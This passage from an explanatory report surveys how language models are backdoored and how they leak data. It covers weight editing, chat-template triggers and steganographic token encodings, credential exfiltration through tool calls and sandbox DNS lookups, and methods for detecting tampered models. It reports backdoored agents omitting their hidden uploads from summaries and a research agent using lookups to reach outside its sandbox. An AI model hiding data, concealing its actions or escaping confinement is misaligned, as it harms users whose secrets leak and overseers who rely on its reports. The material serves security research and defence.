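In a model with 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 made the attack succeed 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the training run. The 7-billion-weight version used 125 poisoned examples out of 625. ProjectDiscovery considers this consistent with the finding that the required number stays roughly constant as models grow. These results support that finding only weakly, because the number rose about eightfold and the larger model also had a harder task, with eleven tools to choose from instead of two.

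AISLE used a type of work as the trigger instead of a secret phrase. Its researcher fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert a malicious line only when editing the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. All of the models' kernel edits contained the line, but a company that tested such a model on other code would not find it. Making each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics card.

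Customers can also put a backdoor into their own model by accident. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned checkpoints, can lead to remote code execution through a coding agent. For example, an insurer could download a clean model from the model's developer, then introduce a backdoor by fine-tuning it on a stranger's dataset.

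### Editing the weights directly

Fine-tuning usually adjusts many weights by small amounts. An attacker can also rewrite a few weights by hand or have an AI agent do it.

A language model processes text in layers. At each position in the text it carries a long list of numbers, h, which represents what it has worked out so far, and each layer adds something to this list. Much of the addition comes from units called neurons. In most current models these are gated, and a single neuron adds

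silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

Here g, u and d are three lists of the neuron's weights. The product g · h multiplies the matching entries of g and h and adds up the results, so it is large when h contains the pattern stored in g and negative when h points the other way. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) acts as the gate. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, silu(10) is 9.9995 and silu(−10) is about −0.0005. When g · h is −10, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever is in u and d. When g · h is 10, it adds a large multiple of d, which can raise the score of one token above all others.

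An attacker therefore wants a neuron whose gate stays shut on ordinary text and opens when the trigger has appeared. Silencing some neurons in a large model barely changes its predictions on ordinary inputs, so the attacker can overwrite them with little damage. A single neuron can force one token. A longer payload uses several neurons. The second opens only after both the trigger and the first payload token have appeared, the third opens after the second token, and so on. A command to download and run a script takes only a handful of tokens, and the script can carry out the rest of the attack.

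Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, built such a backdoor at Microsoft and named the method Lazarus. They edited only the last layer of neurons. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line agents, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, using 23 recorded agent runs as examples. The edited model then produced the whole payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs, whether the trigger was in the user's request or appeared later in the task. In more than 2,000 runs without the trigger, it never produced the payload.

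The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. With six edited neurons and 23 examples, the attack success rate was 51.0%, and using about 2,400 examples raised it to 83.7%. Zeng and colleagues also succeeded with a third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it.

These rates measure how often the model's predicted tokens contained the payload when the researchers replayed recorded runs, not how often an attacker broke in. In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a short message. A real attack would also have to match the format that the customer's agent harness accepts. When Zeng and colleagues tried to make one edit to the Qwen model work with several harnesses, it predicted the correct command in 75% and 26% of runs for two harnesses whose formats were in the training examples, and in 40% for a third whose format was not. An attacker who doesn't know how a customer will run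 the model should expect a success rate below the headline figure.

The paper describes the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks, which slightly overstates its results. The clean Qwen model solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks, while two edited versions solved 37 each. The four-task difference could easily be chance, and few customers would reject a model because of it, but the experiment does not establish that the edit leaves performance unharmed.

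The attacker needs write access to the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that an attacker could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company trains itself are also at risk. Microsoft had not observed any attackers using the technique.

The expertise required is also falling. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026, and people then spent months refining and testing it. For *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) left the whole job to AI agents. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 a model that processes both images and text, specified the trigger's size limits and the desired payload, and forbade training. The agents examined the weights,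 edited them and designed the trigger.

One set of experiments put backdoors into content moderation models, which decide whether an image is safe to publish. The trigger changed each pixel's brightness values by at most 4 steps on a scale that usually has 256, a change too small for a person to see. Adding the trigger made the backdoored models accept as safe between 93% and 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by no more than two percentage points. The backdoors also worked with moderation policies that the agents had not been given, which matters because an attacker usually doesn't know the customer's policy.

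In another set, the target models read text from documents, and the trigger was meant to make them answer "1337" to any question. The success rate ranged from 78% to 100%. It was lowest on shop receipts, where the trigger often failed to produce "1337" on tall, narrow images but still garbled the answer. Each completed run cost less than $30 and changed less than 0.03% of the model's weights.

The agents modified ShieldGemma 2, a Google moderation model, in different ways. Opus altered the last layer to favour the answer "safe". Mythos altered the part that processes images, so that the rest of the model processed a picture with the trigger as a blank grey one, which it correctly classified as harmless. Dabholkar and colleagues described the task to the agents as ordinary weight editing, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the six runs on moderation models.

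*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) helps show how general these results are. In Microsoft's small Phi-2 model, 332 seconds of work and changes to about 0.0002% of the weights were enough to make a trigger produce a short marker word. But the method did not work equally well on all 18 models in the study, and a recorded attempt on Qwen3-8B scored almost zero. Tanveer also distinguishes between a model writing a correctly formatted tool request and an agent carrying it out, since the harness can refuse the request.

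### Chat templates

A backdoor in a chat template needs no change to the weights, and its logic fits in two lines. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, a revised version of their February study of eighteen models, define the altered template T′ in terms of the original T. For a conversation m:

T′(m) = hidden instruction followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

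T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The second line satisfies the agreement condition for a backdoor exactly. Without the trigger, the same weights receive the same text as before, so no test on ordinary inputs can distinguish the altered package from the original. A poisoned or edited model satisfies the condition only approximately.

Once the trigger is present, the attack's success depends on how readily the model follows instructions. The template puts the hidden instruction first, ahead of any standing instructions from the company that runs the model, and models learn in training to give text in that position the most authority. This helps explain the steep fall in factual accuracy measured in the February study. Fogel and colleagues point out that a model that follows instructions more reliably may also be easier to exploit in this way.

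The later version of the study adds tests on agents. In 3,868 trial runs on two standard agent benchmarks, the altered templates took control of the agents' tool use and got past every prompt-injection defence the benchmarks included. Those defences check for malicious instructions in the user's message or in material the agent retrieves, but the template adds its instruction to the part of the prompt that they treat as trusted. The researchers also made two real agent programs, BrowserUse and OpenHands, leak credentials and insert malicious code into software.

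The attacker needs only to download a model, change its template and upload the result. Adding fewer than ten lines is enough, even though the template may have hundreds. Developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller GGUF versions, so one more upload attracts little attention. Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April 2026. The attack works only if the customer's software uses the template in the download. A company that supplies its own copy of the original template removes the backdoor.

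### Comparing the four routes

| Route | Access needed | Cost in the experiments | Effect of later training | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A way to get text into the developer's data | 250 documents, and no training bill for the attacker | Clean training slowly weakened one backdoor; evidence on safety training is mixed | The documents, if the developer kept the data |
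| Fine-tuning | A copy of the model and a way to distribute it, or influence over somebody's dataset | Under $50 and a few hours | Survived several kinds of safety training | Small changes to many weights, as in an honest fine-tune |
| Weight editing | A copy of the model and a way to distribute it, or write access to a customer's copy | Under $30 and one to two and a half hours with an AI agent | Largely unknown | Large changes to a few weights |
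| Chat template | A copy of the model and a way to distribute it | A few lines of text | None, unless someone replaces the template | Readable text in the download |

The costs are not fully comparable, because the figures for fine-tuning and weight editing cover computing or AI use but not the researchers' time, and nobody has measured what it would take to get 250 documents past a large developer's filters. Still, the figures show that money is no longer much of an obstacle on any route. The access each route requires is a more important difference. Poisoning web text is the only way an outsider could put a trigger into a well-known developer's official release without breaking in or recruiting an insider. On the other routes, the attacker must either persuade someone to download an altered copy or gain access to a system where the model is stored.

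Persistence matters because most models go through more training after an attacker has had a chance to alter them. The strongest evidence for it comes from Sleeper Agents, which studied backdoors added by fine-tuning. For poisoned pretraining data, Souly and colleagues found that the German-switching trigger slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test realistic safety training, but they mention an earlier study in which gibberish triggers survived it. That study's models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size. A newer experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026), cited by Zeng and colleagues, begins to fill the gap left by Souly and colleagues. In it, poisoned pretraining data gave agents a command-running backdoor that survived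 later clean training.

The formula suggests that a backdoor made by editing weights could survive further training. A neuron that stays inactive on ordinary text contributes nothing to the model's errors on that text, so training on such text should leave the neuron almost unchanged. But training also changes the earlier layers, and with them the numbers in h, so the gate might stop responding to its trigger or start opening without it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger, and Tanveer warns that persistence through later fine-tuning, merging or conversion "must be evaluated rather than assumed".

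Quantisation has had more testing. Dabholkar and colleagues rounded their edited models to 8 and 4 bits. The ShieldGemma model that Opus had edited kept a perfect attack success rate at both settings. In most other cases the payload disappeared, but the model also stopped working properly. QwenGuard, for example, gave malformed answers to nearly all clean inputs at 8 bits, although an unedited copy still worked after the same rounding. They conclude that quantisation either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model, but the QwenGuard model that Opus had edited lost its backdoor at 4 bits and still agreed with an unedited copy on 98% of clean inputs. A customer cannot know in advance which outcome to expect.

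Who can find the traces of a trigger depends on how it was put in. Anyone who opens the template can read an instruction hidden there, and comparing the template with the original developer's version takes seconds. An edited neuron stands out if the customer has the original weights, and sometimes without them. A malicious fine-tune is harder to recognise from its weights, because an honest one also changes them broadly. If the training data was poisoned, the clearest evidence is in that data, which the customer will probably never see, and there may be no clean version of the model for comparison.

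## Hiding data in a model's outputs

ProjectDiscovery's backdoored coding agent needed a tool to send credentials to a server. A model without tools can also leak data it processes by hiding it in the text it writes.

### The parts of a covert channel

A covert output channel has four parts: a secret in the model's input, an encoding that turns the secret into choices of words, an output that leaves the organisation, and an observer who knows the code. At the insurer, the secret might be a password in a case file, and the output might be a polite letter to a claimant. An attacker who had published the model could file a small claim, wait for the letter and decode it without accessing the insurer's computers. All four parts are necessary. For example, if the model's outputs never leave the company, no outsider learns anything from them.

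Unlike a triggered backdoor, a covert channel can run on every output. In the earlier notation, P(x) is then 1 for every input, and the agreement condition never applies. A customer can therefore see the payload without guessing a trigger, but has to recognise it in a normal-looking letter. A designer can also combine a trigger with a covert channel. The models in *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) encode a secret in their answers to some requests and behave normally on others.

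A watermark also uses a hidden rule to skew a model's choice of tokens, so that the model's owner can later recognise the text as machine-written. A typical watermark marks every text in the same way, whatever the prompt contains, so it reveals the text's source but nothing about the input. The pattern in a covert channel, by contrast, changes with the secret being sent.

### A two-letter secret

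In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained language models to leak secrets through their choice of tokens. They illustrate the method with the secret "os". Computers commonly store a letter as eight bits, and in ASCII "o" is 01101111 and "s" is 01110011. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, so an even number can stand for 0 and an odd number for 1. To leak "os", the model has to write sixteen tokens whose numbers are even or odd in the same order as the bits.

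In the example, a user asks how to get a harbour berth for a sailboat, and the answer begins with these tokens:

| Letter | Bits | Tokens, with their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| o | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | A (32), harbor (57511), with (449), a (264), sail (30503), boat (38865), comma (11), nice (6555) |
| s | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 | exclamation mark (0), Getting (25531), an (459), harbor (57511), boat (15688), slip (21818), for (369), your (701) |

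To read the secret, the observer runs the text through the same tokenizer, which anyone can download, and notes whether each token ID is even or odd.

The encoding also causes a grammatical error in the example. The second row should read "a harbor", but "a" has the number 264, which would have sent a 0, so the answer has "an harbor" instead.

Another weakness of the code is that every lower-case letter in ASCII starts with 011, so the same even, odd, odd pattern repeats every eight tokens. This fixes twelve of the 32 bits in a four-letter secret. If odd and even tokens were equally common, a clean model would match all twelve by chance about once in 4,000 outputs, so anyone who thought of checking would soon find the channel. Encrypting the secret first would remove the pattern.

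### How much a text can hold

With two groups of tokens, each token carries one bit. If the designer divides the vocabulary into k groups, each token identifies one of k groups and so carries log₂ k bits, and a secret of m bits takes m / log₂ k tokens. A 32-bit secret needs 32 tokens with two groups, 16 with four and only 4 with 256. But each of 256 groups contains a tiny part of the vocabulary, and often no token in the required group will fit the sentence.

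The more basic limit is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is. For the next token it is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four has two bits. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative the other 0.05. The entropy is then only 0.29 bits, which leaves little room to hide a message.

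If M is the hidden message and S is the text, the observer learns

I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M)

The last term is the uncertainty about the text that remains for someone who knows the message. It can't be negative, so the observer learns at most H(S). If the text has to look statistically normal, H(S) must equal the entropy of ordinary text, so that entropy is the limit for a well-hidden channel. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that a hidden message can come close to this limit in long texts, at least when each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

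The odd-even scheme ignores the limit and sends one bit with every token. Even where the sentence calls for "Paris", it has to write something worse half the time. A 200-token letter can carry 200 bits, or 25 characters, which is enough for a password but far too little for a medical file, unless the attacker can collect many letters.

### What the TrojanStego models achieved

Meier and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, on about 405,000 examples each. Every prompt began with a labelled four-letter secret. The table gives results for fully fine-tuned models on secrets that were not in the training data.

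| Model and prompts | Correct bits | Whole secret recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompts used in training | 99.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama, new prompts | 97.1% | 56.1% |
| Ministral, prompts used in training | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| Ministral, new prompts | 92.1% | 59.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 87% as the result for held-out prompts, but the results table lists it for prompts used in training. For an attacker who can't predict what the victim will ask, 56% is the more relevant figure. The secrets also contain less information than "32-bit secrets" suggests, because four lower-case letters have only 26⁴, or 456,976, combinations, which is about 19 bits.

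On new prompts, 92.1% of Ministral's bits were correct. If the errors were independent, only 7% of the secrets would be recovered exactly, but 59.7% were, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of badly garbled outputs. An attacker who obtains several outputs containing the same secret can take a majority vote on each bit. With three outputs, this raised the share of Ministral's secrets recovered exactly from 78% to 97%.

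These tests favored the attacker because the secret came at the start of the prompt, after the word "Key". When the researchers placed it inside long unrelated text, the share of correct bits dropped from 96% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. For secrets of 40 to 64 bits, longer than any in training, the share was between 80.4% and 88.5%. An insurer's secrets would be scattered through case files without labels, so these models would probably miss most of them, though training on more varied examples might fix that.

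The abstract also claims that the models can evade human detection, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own study of human readers. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of outputs, one clean and one altered, and by majority vote they identified the altered Llama output 91% of the time. When they judged 200 outputs one at a time, they were right 79% of the time. The figures for Ministral were 86% and 80%, and guessing would have given 50% in both tests. Annotators mentioned odd spellings and capital letters, which appear when the natural token is in the wrong group. They knew that some outputs might be compromised, and a busy claims clerk would probably notice less. But the study didn't test unwarned readers, so it gives no evidence that they would miss the altered outputs.

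Lower scores on standard benchmarks would also have raised suspicion. The fully fine-tuned Llama model lost 11.3% on two general tests, MMLU and BBH. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, Llama lost up to 19.4% and Ministral up to 55.3%. Meier and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a narrow task with less familiar benchmarks.

The channel was also easy to destroy. After further training on about 1,500 harmless examples, the share of correct bits fell to 65% and no secret was recovered in full. After 7,000, decoding was no better than guessing. Paraphrasing the output also disrupts the channel, since each replaced token has an even chance of flipping its bit, and inserting a word shifts every bit after it. A designer could make the code more robust by adding redundancy.

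In a follow-up study, *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) showed that a classifier could recover the data hidden by earlier schemes with 100% accuracy. They then grouped tokens by the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it, instead of arbitrarily. This made the data harder for a classifier to recover and easier for the attacker to receive. In adapter versions of the two 8B models, the attacker's rate of exact recovery rose from 17% to 30% for Llama and from 24% to 43% for Ministral, so the attacker would still miss more than half of the secrets.

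### Steganography that statistics cannot detect

Better-designed codes need not distort the text at all. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, start from a definition that Christian Cachin proposed in 1998. Let C be the probability distribution of ordinary text, and S the distribution of text with hidden messages. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(C, S) measures how much the two differ, and it is zero only if they are identical. A method is perfectly secure if

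KL(C, S) = 0

Neither a statistical test nor a human reader can then tell the two kinds of text apart, because there is no difference to find.

The sender first encrypts the message, which makes its bits look like coin flips. The next step is to build a coupling, a table of joint probabilities for messages and texts. Its totals have to match the probabilities of the encrypted message in one direction and those of ordinary text in the other. For one encrypted bit and the "Paris" example, the table could be:

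| | "Paris" | The alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bit is 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

To send a 0, the sender always writes "Paris". To send a 1, the sender writes "Paris" nine times out of ten and an alternative once. If 0s and 1s are equally likely, "Paris" appears 95% of the time, as it does in ordinary text, so an observer can't detect the message from this choice. The alternative proves to the receiver that the bit is 1, but "Paris" raises the chance of a 0 only from 50% to 53%, so the receiver updates the estimate over many tokens until the message is almost certain.

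Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it follows such a table. They also prove which tables carry the most information. If X is the encrypted message,

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

The first two terms on the right are fixed, so the best table is the one with the lowest joint entropy H(X, S). Finding it exactly is very hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum.

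They tested their algorithm by hiding random 80-bit strings in text from GPT-2, synthetic speech and computer-generated images. The output differed from ordinary output by no more than the computer's rounding error, while the differences for three older methods were generally many orders of magnitude larger. They also say that a 30-second voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes, but this exceeds the entropy ceiling. At 24,000 samples a second and 0.35 bits of entropy per sample, the recording has about 252 kilobits (32 kilobytes) of entropy, so they presumably meant kilobits.

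The proof assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key and know the exact distribution of ordinary text, that the text arrives unaltered, and that the adversary only observes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that knowing this distribution is "often unrealistic". *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the algorithm makes some bit errors and needs too much computation to be practical with a full vocabulary. The original tests had fewer than one error per million bits, but those with GPT-2 allowed only the more likely tokens.

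The theory also assumes that the sender controls how each token is picked. With a downloaded model, the customer's own software picks the tokens. Tampered software could follow the table exactly, but tampered weights can only shift the probabilities. The shift has to depend on the secret, because otherwise the text would carry no information about it. A customer with a clean reference model could therefore, in principle, detect the shift by running the same prompt many times on both models. The theorem rules out detection by someone who sees only the finished letters, but a customer who holds the weights has more to examine.

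### Leaks through an agent's tool calls

An agent's tool calls are also outputs, and they can carry much more hidden data than the wording of a letter. A single web request can hold a whole password, which a letter would have to spread over dozens of word choices. The call needs little disguise because the user often reads only the agent's final reply. In three studies from 2026, researchers trained agents to leak data this way.

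*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that work normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, they make the tool call the user's task requires and add a second one that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers trained six versions of two Qwen3 models on synthetic programming conversations. The malicious call appeared in 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 test requests with the trigger, compared with 0% to 0.6% without it.

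None of the triggered replies mentioned the upload when the models always picked the most likely token, and fewer than 0.4% did at higher temperatures. The models needed no special training to omit it. The researchers had made each poisoned conversation by inserting one call into a clean one, so the replies in the training data never mentioned the upload. When they showed the untampered model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses. An agent's summary is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

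Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the training data in 161 runs. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, however small the clean dataset was. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed clearly varies with the task, since ProjectDiscovery had some success with 15. The clean examples kept the payload tied to its trigger. When they were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models produced the payload on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples outnumbered them. Pallakonda and colleagues' results all come from one payload, one trigger and one family of models.

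*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that uses topics as triggers. The attack targets agents that remember details about their users and can search the web. When a user's question contains certain words, such as "memory" and "care" in an assistant for people looking after Alzheimer's patients, the agent looks up the stored details and sends them to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request. In tests on three models and three subjects, this happened for 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing a trigger.

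With a trigger of two or more words, the false activation rate was at most 0.3%. But the test used 5,000 questions from a general collection, few of which would be about dementia care. The attacker wants to reach carers, who often use dementia-related words, so the rate among them could be much higher.

The attacker's server can also return text that leads the user to reveal more. Zhang and Pei estimate that five rounds could yield nearly eight of ten personal details. They calculated this from single-round results and call it an upper bound because it assumes the user keeps answering follow-up questions.

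Organisations often run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little or no internet access. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, a study from the security company JFrog, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) leaked a secret from a sandbox that blocked everything except name lookups. These lookups turn a name such as example.com into a network address, and many sandboxes allow them because much software fails without them. A request for an unfamiliar name travels from server to server until it reaches the one responsible for that name. An attacker who runs that server can read data placed in the name, even though the sandbox never connects to the attacker directly.

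The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B that leaked a test secret in the first turn of a conversation whenever the model had a shell tool. They ran it in 45 combinations of tool format and sandbox condition, and all 45 results were as expected. The model issued the malicious command in all 40 runs with a shell tool, but in 15 of them the researchers had removed the secret, the network or the lookup program, so nothing could leak. In the five runs without tools, the model did not attempt the leak, so a customer who tested it only as a chatbot would have found nothing. The unmodified base model did not attempt the leak in any of its 24 runs.

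The model produced the command in all 20 trials in which its standing instructions told it not to run such commands. In ten further trials, it did not disclose what it had done when asked directly. But it had memorised a single command, identical every time, and rarely used it in a tool format that was missing from its training. The attack also requires a harness that executes the call without asking for approval, a secret the agent can access, and lookups that reach the public internet. A sandbox that answers lookups only for approved names closes the channel.

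Agents can find this route without an attacker's help. Haryati and Zychlinski cite an OpenAI incident in which a research agent with no malicious training found that its sandbox still allowed lookups and used them to query an outside chatbot.

| Study | Trigger | Data sent | Payload with trigger | Payload without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | The year 2026 in the system date | Credentials | 99.6–99.9% of requests | 0–0.6% |
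| Zhang and Pei | Words about a topic | Stored personal details | 94.3–98.8% of questions | 0.8–1.2% with one-word triggers, 0.1–0.3% with longer ones |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | An available shell tool | A test secret | 40 of 40 runs | 0 of 5 runs |

All three studies used harmless stand-ins for real secrets. Their success rates measure how often the model issued a call, whether or not any data got out. Later sections cover checks on such calls, including lookup logs and decoy secrets.

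### Models that store their training data

Data can also leak through the trained model itself. Suppose the insurer trains a model on its confidential claims letters and then publishes it or lets customers query it. The model could then expose information from those letters outside the company.

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies customers who train a model on private data with somebody else's code. The code has no network connection, so its author can get the data only through the finished model. One method writes the data into the last binary digits of each weight, which barely affect accuracy. A model with 8 billion weights could hold a gigabyte at one bit per weight, though rounding the weights to 4 bits would normally erase the hidden data. Other methods store the data in the weights' signs, or adjust the weights during training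 to correlate with the data. One such attack extracted 70% of a text classifier's 10,000 training documents without reducing its accuracy.

If an attacker can only query the model, the malicious code can add made-up inputs to the training set, with labels that encode the private data. The attacker later submits the same inputs and reads the data from the model's answers. A classifier with c possible labels reveals up to log₂ c bits per answer. Song and colleagues reconstructed 17 faces from a model whose only answers were "male" and "female". At one bit per answer, a 50-by-50-pixel greyscale picture with the usual 8 bits per pixel takes 20,000 queries, so a limit on queries would slow the attacker down.

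A tampered model can capture data even when the customer's training code is honest. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, put "data traps" into models that a customer would later fine-tune. In its simplest form, a trap is a unit that computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the input, and the attacker has set the weights w and b so that h is positive only for rare inputs. When the model trains on such an input, an ordinary training step changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg, where η is the step size and g measures how the model's error changes with h. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the private training example. The same step usually also turns the unit off permanently, so later examples can't overwrite the stored one.

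Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from the image model ViT and the text model BERT, including nearly complete sentences. The traps reduced accuracy, and some that failed to switch off could ruin the model, so the reported results exclude runs in which this happened. The attacker generally needed the fine-tuned weights. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr reconstructed inputs only from a much simpler network. They also assumed that the customer retrains every weight and did not test adapters.

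Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, applied the idea to language models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Their attacker trains a model to repeat requests from its training data when given a special instruction, then releases the model. A customer fine-tunes it on private examples and offers it as a service. When the attacker sends the instruction, the model repeats requests from the customer's examples, even though it was trained to do this on different data. In the best practical case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private requests word for word, and 94.9% if the attacker knew how they began.

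The attack relies on a setting, the default in several training programs including a popular one from Hugging Face, that trains the model to predict users' requests as well as the answers. Training only on the answers removes the condition that Zhang and colleagues identify as the basis of the attack. The attacker must also be able to query the fine-tuned model, so a model that only the insurer's staff can use is much safer.

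Another 2024 paper, which shares the main title *Privacy Backdoors* with Feng and Tramèr's, recommends that developers publish checksums of their models so that customers can recognise an altered copy. This would help customers detect a model that a stranger had altered to add a trap and then uploaded again, but not a trap planted by the original provider, as in Zhang and colleagues' study.

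## Comparing a suspect model's outputs with a reference

A checksum shows whether a downloaded file is identical to the original, but not what any difference does. To find out, a customer can run the model and compare its outputs with outputs that should match. This is an input-output diff test, and it has two forms.

In a two-model test, the tester gives the same inputs to the suspect model f and a reference model f₀, which is a trusted or declared earlier version, and looks for an input x on which f(x) differs from f₀(x). The tester doesn't have to guess the trigger, but does need a clean reference and at least one test input that happens to contain the trigger.

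A paired-prompt test gives the suspect model two inputs that differ in only one feature, the candidate trigger. CrowdStrike used this test on DeepSeek-R1, changing only a phrase about the customer between requests. The test doesn't need a second model, which helps when an insider may have tampered with the original, but it finds only triggers that somebody has thought of.

A tester who has both models can add the candidate trigger to each model's inputs and compare the outputs. This helps the tester avoid mistaking a feature for a trigger when it would disturb any model, as the yellow square did in the traffic-sign experiments.

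### Running a test

Suppose the insurer has downloaded a fine-tune of a well-known base model and needs a reference for a two-model test. Ideally, the reference would differ from the suspect only by the tampering. For a quantised copy, the insurer can come close by quantising the developer's original weights with the same settings. For a fine-tune, it usually has to use the base model, so the outputs may also differ in ways the fine-tuner intended. If the base model already contains the backdoor, both models will produce the payload, and the test won't show it as a difference.

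The uploader may also have named the wrong base model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check a claimed parent by giving it and the suspect model random prompts, counting how often the two choose the same next token, and comparing this rate with the rates for unrelated control models. In tests on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the parent-child pairs the method reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all the real pairs. The tests did not include models whose fine-tuners had tried to disguise their origin.

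The prompts should resemble the insurer's real work, and each needs several runs on each model because sampling makes answers vary. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but then the tester sees only each model's most likely answer. A payload that appears in a fifth of sampled answers could go unnoticed.

The tester also needs a measure of distance between the two models' outputs. For a model that sorts letters, this can be the difference in how often each label appears. For an agent, it can be a list of the tool calls that only one of the models made. To set a threshold, the tester can run the reference against itself and see how large the distance gets by chance. If one in 1,000 of these comparisons exceeds the threshold, a test with 10,000 prompts will still produce about ten false alarms.

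Finally, a person reads the outliers and runs those prompts again. Individual outliers matter more than the overall average, which barely changes if a payload appears on only one prompt in 10,000. The reviewer can easily recognise an unexpected upload but may miss a subtle security hole in a long program.

### Telling a changed model from chance

Copies of a model can give different answers even when nobody has tampered with them and sampling is turned off. Computers round the result of each calculation, and different graphics cards may add the same numbers in a different order, so the token scores can differ in their last digits. When two tokens have almost the same score, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the text that follows then differs too. Quantisation changes the outputs more, and legitimate fine-tuning usually changes them more still.

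A tester therefore has to check whether two models' outputs differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for customers who use a model through an online service and suspect that the provider has changed it. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy. The starting assumption is that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

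The test measures the distance between the two sets with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service, E means the average, and k measures how similar two answers are. If the service runs the reference model unchanged, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues got the best results by letting k count the positions at which two answers have the same token. With that choice, the formula for a single prompt simplifies to

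MMD = Σ_i Σ_v (p_i(v) − q_i(v))²

where p_i(v) is the probability that the reference has token v at position i, and q_i(v) is the same probability for the service. Suppose the answers are one word long, and the reference says "approve" 60% of the time and "refer" 40% of the time, while the service says them 70% and 30% of the time. The MMD is then 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Two samples of answers differ even when they come from the same model. To measure how much they differ by chance, the researchers drew two samples from the reference 1,000 times and calculated the distance between them each time. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the one between the reference and the service. The test flags the service if the p-value is below 0.05. When extra reference answers are too expensive, the customer can instead shuffle the existing answers between the two sets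 and recalculate the distance.

In the main experiment, five models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with an average of ten continuations per passage. The researchers had altered the models by quantising them or adding a watermark. The test's median power was 77.4%, meaning it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a change that few customers would mind.

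Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. This was true even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning had affected outputs well beyond the subject of its training data. This sensitivity is useful to a customer who was promised an unmodified model, but it is a problem for one who knowingly downloaded a fine-tune, because a legitimate fine-tune will often fail the test.

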